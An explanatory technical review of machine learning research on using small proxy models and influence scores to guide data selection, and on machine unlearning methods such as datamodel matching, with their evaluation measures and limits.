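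In *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) found that small proxy models can misrank datasets when they are all trained with the same settings. Researchers usually train proxies this way, but developers tune a large model's settings to its data. Wang and colleagues ranked 23 datasets using a 125-million-parameter proxy with a standard learning rate (the size of each training step). The ranking differed greatly from the one produced with tuned 1-billion-parameter models. In one case, slightly raising the learning rate reversed the order of two versions of the same dataset.

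They explain this by looking at a single training step. If η is the learning rate, g the gradient on the training data, v the gradient of the validation loss and H that loss's curvature matrix, the validation loss changes by about

−η v·g + ½η² g·Hg.

When η is tiny, the first term decides which dataset looks better. At ordinary learning rates, the second term can outweigh it and reverse the ranking. Wang and colleagues therefore trained the proxies with a learning rate at least 30 times smaller than usual. These proxies learn little, but the correlation between their ranking of the datasets and that of the tuned large models rose above 0.95.

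A regression surrogate can also work at the level of whole sources. RegMix fits a regression to many small runs with different mixtures of sources, then uses it to choose the mixture for a large run. It estimates only a few proportions instead of millions of weights. *Small Models Scout Bottleneck Order for Large-Model Data Control* (2026) used RegMix as a baseline.

Choosing individual examples has had more mixed results. *Large-Scale Data Selection for Instruction Tuning* (Ivison, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) chose 10,000 examples at a time to fine-tune the 7-billion-parameter language model Llama 2. When the pool held 200,000 examples, the gradient-based method LESS averaged 44.2 on seven tasks, compared with 42.2 for the better of two random selections. A simpler method that picked examples with internal representations similar to the target's averaged 46.4.

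Ivison and colleagues then enlarged the pool to 5.8 million examples, which was too many to run LESS with the compute they had. The similarity method improved to 50.5, but four others got worse, including three that had already been below random selection. A larger pool should help when the score is good, but it also contains more examples that a poor score badly overrates, which can make the selection worse. This winner's curse could explain part of the decline, though they didn't test for it. Random selection also did slightly worse with the larger pool.

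Retraining has sometimes contradicted the scores. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, used influence functions to find the fine-tuning examples that most affected whether a model declines to answer unanswerable questions. They tested four models with 1 to 7 billion parameters. Deleting the chosen 2.5% of examples, or doubling their weight, had weak and unstable effects, sometimes in the wrong direction. Rewriting the responses in the same examples had a strong effect. The scores could therefore be used to find examples that could affect the behaviour, but not to reliably predict the effect of removing them.

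Paulo and colleagues had more success with larger removals. Removing the 20% of bad-advice examples with the highest scores lowered the rate of harmful answers from about 45% to 40%, and removing the 20% with the lowest scores raised it to almost 55%. Removing a random 20% made almost no difference. They computed these scores on the same model they retrained. Scores from two runs of the same model had a rank correlation of 0.75 to 0.85, but the correlation between scores from different models was mostly 0.3 to 0.6 for car advice and sometimes negative for career and education advice.

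Selection has nevertheless carried over to much larger models. AirRep's rankings held for models 14 times the size of those it learned from, and *SPICE* (2026) used proxies with 0.5 billion and 7 billion parameters to choose a tenth of the fine-tuning data for models with over 70 billion. The large models did at least as well as models fine-tuned on all the data. Those proxies belonged to the same family as the large models, and a Llama proxy chose data poorly for a Qwen model of similar size. Paulo and colleagues found no such pattern in their tests, where the best scores for a Llama or Qwen model sometimes came from another family. A proxy from the same family is therefore a sensible default, but it doesn't guarantee that the scores will transfer.

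## Carrying out deletion requests with a surrogate's predictions

A company that receives a deletion request has to change its model, not just predict how the model would differ without the data. Machine unlearning means changing a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never been trained on certain data. The forget set is the data to remove, and the retain set is the rest of the training data. Retraining from scratch on only the retain set achieves this goal exactly. Other methods are meant to produce the same result with far less computation, so researchers judge them by how closely they approximate retraining.

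Because of training noise, the standard is a distribution of models, not a single one. Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026), in *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining*, give the usual formal definition. For every set M of possible models, it requires that

Pr(unlearned model is in M) ≤ e^ε × Pr(retrained model is in M) + δ,

and that the same holds with the two models swapped. If ε and δ are both zero, the distributions are identical. If both are small, someone who inspects the model can do little better than guess whether it came from unlearning or retraining.

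### The missing targets

Most unlearning methods for neural networks fine-tune the existing model. Gradient ascent changes the parameters to raise the loss on the forget set, often alternating with ordinary training on the retain set to limit the damage. But retraining without the forget set raises the loss on each deleted example only to a particular level, and for some examples it hardly raises it at all. Fine-tuning methods don't have these levels to aim for, which *Attribute-to-Delete* (Georgiev, Rinberg et al., 2024) calls the missing-targets problem. In the paper's tests of SCRUB, a well-known fine-tuning method, different photographs reached the right level at different times and many then overshot it, so no single stopping time suited them all.

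Gradient ascent raises the model's loss on the deleted examples, which is the wrong goal when those examples were chosen at random. A model retrained without them should be about as accurate on them as on new test examples, because it was trained on neither. *Ascent Fails to Forget* (Mavrothalassitis, Puigdemont and colleagues, 2025) proves that the two accuracies differ by ε or more with probability at most 2 exp(−2nε²), where n is the number of deleted examples. For 500 deleted photographs, the chance of a gap of 10 percentage points or more is below 0.01%. If a retrained classifier gets 88% of test photographs right, it should also get about 88% of the deleted ones right, so a method that makes the model fail on the deleted photographs moves it away from what retraining would produce.

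### Datamodel matching

A surrogate can supply the missing targets. Georgiev and colleagues' method, datamodel matching, has four steps:

1. Before any request arrives, train many networks on random halves of the data and use their outputs to fit linear datamodels. Each datamodel predicts the score that a network gives to one class on one image.
2. When a request arrives, combine the forget set with a random sample of the retain set.
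3. For each image x in this combined set, compute the target h(x) = f(x) − Σ βᵢ(x). Here f(x) is the current model's score for a class, βᵢ(x) is the datamodel weight of training example i, and the sum runs over the forget set.
4. Fine-tune the current model to minimise the squared difference between its scores and the targets.

Suppose the model gives a deleted photograph a score of 6.0 for "cat", and the surrogate's weights for the deleted examples sum to 2.5. The target score is then 6.0 − 2.5 = 3.5. Once the model's score reaches 3.5, that photograph no longer contributes to the parameter updates, whereas gradient ascent would keep lowering the score.

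The sum of the weights doesn't depend on which seed produced the current model, so the targets shift every model's score by the same amount. They therefore can't reproduce the effect of a removal that makes retrained models more or less variable.

A company could stop after step 3 and correct the model's outputs as it produces them. But every new input would need its own datamodel, and the original model, which learned from the deleted data, would still exist. Fine-tuning avoids both problems if the changes carry over to images outside the sample. Georgiev and colleagues found that the changes carried over when the sample contained at least about 4% of the training set. For CIFAR-10 that is 2,000 images, which require 20,000 regressions, one for each of the ten classes per image.

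The sample must also include the deleted examples. In a small linear regression with more parameters than data, matching the right outputs on retained examples alone made almost no progress, because the parameters had to move in directions that the retained data hardly constrained.

### Matching a model that really was retrained

An unlearned model can be wrong because the surrogate gave it bad targets or because fine-tuning failed to reach good ones. To separate these errors, Georgiev and colleagues also fine-tuned towards the outputs of models they had retrained without the forget set. This method, which they call oracle matching, has no practical use, since anyone with the retrained model could use that model instead, but it measures how well step 4 works with perfect targets.

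Oracle matching closely reproduced the retrained models' outputs with less than 5% of the computation of full retraining. A network trained from scratch needed more than 60% of a full run to do as well on the forget set. For the forget sets tested, matching the datamodels' predictions instead of the retrained models' true outputs worked nearly as well, so the surrogate's errors had little effect.

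### Measuring the distance from retraining

Georgiev and colleagues compare the two kinds of models with a measure they call the KL divergence of margins (KLoM). For each image, they record the margins of 100 unlearned and 100 retrained models, limit them to between −100 and 100, and sort them into 20 bins. If p is the share of retrained models in a bin and q the share of unlearned models, the score for that image is

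Σ p ln(p/q), summed over the bins.

If the retrained models split evenly between two bins and the unlearned models split 90 to 10, the score is 0.51. If both sets have the same shares, the score is 0. Empty bins get a tiny positive share to avoid division by zero, which limits the score to about 12. The score also depends on the bins. If they divide the range evenly, each is 10 wide, and a shift of several units within one bin would not change the score.

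An older test measures whether an attacker can tell deleted examples from examples the model never trained on. A ruined model passes this test because it performs equally badly on both. Gradient ascent achieved an almost perfect result while lowering accuracy on held-out images by about 20%. KLoM penalises such damage because retrained models don't have it.

### What they removed and what happened

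Georgiev and colleagues ran their tests on ResNet-9 classifiers trained on CIFAR-10 and ResNet-18 classifiers trained on Living-17, a part of ImageNet with 17 broad classes of living things. They tried nine forget sets on CIFAR-10. Three contained 10, 100 and 500 random images (one passage in the paper gives 1,000 for the largest), and the other six contained 10, 100 or 500 related images, such as dogs facing the same way. They tried three forget sets on Living-17. One contained 500 random images, and the other two each contained 200 images from a single original ImageNet class.

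Datamodel matching came close to full retraining and did better than gradient ascent, training on the retain set alone, and SCRUB. Those three methods often scored worse than leaving the model unchanged, even though the researchers tuned them separately for each forget set. On one set of 500 related photographs, gradient ascent left a classifier with 10.9% accuracy, about the same as random guessing.

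Datamodel matching kept accuracy between 89.5% and 89.9% on all nine CIFAR-10 sets, compared with 88.3% to 88.5% for retrained models. The higher accuracy is not an advantage, because unlearning aims to reproduce the retrained model's behavior. The match was also poor on some retained and test images, and worst on the retained ones. Georgiev and colleagues suspect that fine-tuning undid some of the original model's overfitting.

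Mavrothalassitis and colleagues later used the same measure and the same kinds of forget sets, and confirmed that gradient ascent usually either changes little or breaks the model. They didn't rerun datamodel matching, so their results support the criticism of the older methods but don't confirm that the new one works. They also raised concerns about how much computation datamodel matching requires in total.

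### Paying for the surrogate first

The 5% figure doesn't include step 1. Georgiev and colleagues trained 20,000 networks on random halves of the data, which takes about as much computation as 10,000 full training runs. If each request then takes 5% as much computation as retraining, the method saves computation overall only after about 10,500 requests. They report that 1,000 networks were enough for effective unlearning, which lowers the break-even point to about 530 requests.

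Those calculations assume that the same datamodels serve every request. The experiments tested only single requests, and Georgiev and colleagues warn that many successive updates could change the model so much that the datamodels need refitting. The stored networks and weights also come partly from the deleted data, so a company would have to deal with those too.

TRAK scores can replace the fitted datamodels, using an estimated thousand times less computation. The unlearned models then matched retrained ones less closely, but still more closely than those from the gradient-based methods did. The method is harder to apply to models with many possible outputs, because it needs a prediction for every class. For a language model, that means every word or piece of a word in its vocabulary.

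### Related examples and whole categories

For random forget sets, the surrogate hardly needs to include the effects of training examples on each other. Georgiev and colleagues got equally good targets when they kept only each deleted example's effect on itself. For related sets, this simplification gave clearly worse results, especially on the worst-matched images, because the model's output on a deleted photograph also depended on similar photographs that were deleted with it. The full datamodel includes those effects but still assumes that they are additive.

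The LDS poorly predicted how well a surrogate would work for unlearning. As the number of networks rose from 1,000 to 40,000, the LDS kept improving, but the gains in unlearning levelled off. Georgiev and colleagues suggest that this is because the LDS tests predictions on random halves of the data, whereas unlearning removes a small set of often related examples and keeps the rest.

Their successes on related sets have two limits. First, they chose the six related CIFAR-10 sets using the datamodels' weights, which favours groups the datamodels can detect. Second, no CIFAR-10 forget set contained more than 1% of the training data. Most ImageNet classes have about 1,300 training images, so removing 200 from one class probably also left many similar images behind.

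Dine and Furon (2026), in *Behavioral Guarantees for Proxy-Based Unlearning*, tested a harder removal. They trained classifiers to tell vehicles from animals in CIFAR-10, then tried to unlearn all the airplanes. They fitted one set of datamodels to 1,000 networks, each trained on a random half of the training data, and another to only 200 networks, whose training sets included or left out whole kinds of vehicle or animal. The table shows accuracy on the deleted airplanes. The first two classifiers used features from DINOv2, a pretrained image model.

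| Classifier | Original | Retrained | Random halves | Whole groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 with a linear layer | 99.4% | 51.6% | 98.8% | 48.6% |
| DINOv2 with a small network | 100.0% | 59.1% | 98.8% | 46.7% |
| ResNet-18 | 96.0% | 45.6% | 90.4% | 39.3% |

With random halves of the training set, the method barely unlearned anything, because nearly every half contained about 2,500 of the 5,000 airplanes. Training more networks would probably not have helped much. Rescaling the correction did not help much either, although it did help when Dine and Furon deliberately fitted datamodels to poorly trained networks.

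Sampling whole groups fixed most of the problem and used a fifth as many networks. A company that expects requests from individuals could include or leave out all of one person's data together, so that half of its networks would be trained without that person's data. With millions of people, though, the surrogate would again have millions of weights to estimate.

### What retraining leaves behind

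Exact retraining removes only what the model learned because of the deleted examples. In a plain-language account of their method, Georgiev, Park and colleagues imagine removing the Harry Potter books from a language model's training data. The retrained model might still complete an ordinary sentence from the books about someone making telephone calls, because other texts contain similar sentences.

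Polat, Kurban and colleagues (2026), in *Bounding Retraining Equivalence and the Deletion Floor in Materials Machine Unlearning*, give this remainder a name. The deletion floor of a record is the expected loss on it after proper retraining without it. Similar retained records can keep the floor low. If r is a retained neighbour of the deleted record, the retrained model's error on the deleted record is at most the sum of

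- its error on r;
- the difference between its predictions for the two records;
- the difference between their true values.

Their September 2026 study first measured the floor on artificial data with 90 families of similar records. When they deleted the only member of a family and retrained, the median loss on that record was 0.326 times the original model's test error. The ratio was 0.041, about an eighth as much, when one relative remained, and 0.020 when 15 remained. The datasets with larger families were also larger overall, which may explain part of the decline.

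Polat and colleagues then used 44,344 crystal structures from a public database to predict the energy released or absorbed when each material forms. Because their model was a ridge regression, they could calculate exactly how removing any record would change it. They kept the preprocessing fixed, so a deleted record still had a slight influence through it. For 200 deleted records, the original model's loss was typically 93% of the floor before any unlearning. Unlearning can therefore succeed even if the loss on a deleted record is low, and a loss near the floor isn't evidence that it did. Gradient ascent raised the loss on deleted records to about three times the floor and increased the error on other materials by 8%.

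A record with a low floor can still have had a large influence on the model. Polat and colleagues compared this model with a more flexible one on the same 200 records. The flexible model had a lower floor for 132 of them, meaning that it predicted those materials better without their records. But its prediction changed more after deletion for 172, which shows that it had relied on those records more.

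Removing an ability or a subject from a model altogether takes more than retraining without the listed examples. Triantafillou and colleagues propose calling the removal of specific examples "untraining" and keeping "unlearning" for the removal of everything the examples represent. Unlearning in their sense is judged against a model trained without any example of the subject, including unlisted ones. If an artist asks a company to delete 50 pictures, removing only those pictures is untraining, and the retrained model may still be able to produce the artist's style if the training data also contains copies and imitations.

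### An average match and one person's data

A particular person's data may still affect an unlearned model that closely matches retrained ones on average, because the average error can be small even when the errors on a few examples are large. Those examples may well be the unusual ones, which Feldman and Zhang found networks memorise most.

Dine and Furon's own method replaces the datamodels with simple statistical descriptions of the data. On the deleted airplanes, it reduced the average divergence from the retrained model by about 90%, and its accuracy on them was 61.9%, close to the retrained model's 59.1%. Yet for about 41% of the airplanes, its output was still more like the original model's than the retrained model's. Dine and Furon prove bounds on the average divergence, and they state that these are not privacy guarantees for individual examples.

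KLoM scores each image separately, which is better than a single average, but Georgiev and colleagues report mainly the average and the 95th percentile. In a forget set of 500 photographs, 25 could have any score without affecting the 95th percentile. The test also uses only 100 unlearned models, so a trace of a person's data that appears in none of them could still appear in up to about 3% of such models, at the 95% confidence level. The formal definition covers every possible set of models, however rare, and a certificate requires a proof that the method satisfies it. Gunn's error bound would not be enough, because it covers predicted outputs, not what remains in a fine-tuned model's parameters.

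Those parameters matter if someone trains the model further. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025) reports language and arithmetic experiments in which researchers fine-tuned a model to match a truly retrained model's outputs on both the forget and retain sets. The match was almost perfect, but further training could still bring back what the model seemed to have lost. Datamodel matching uses the same kind of fine-tuning with less accurate targets, so even a perfect surrogate would leave this weakness in place.
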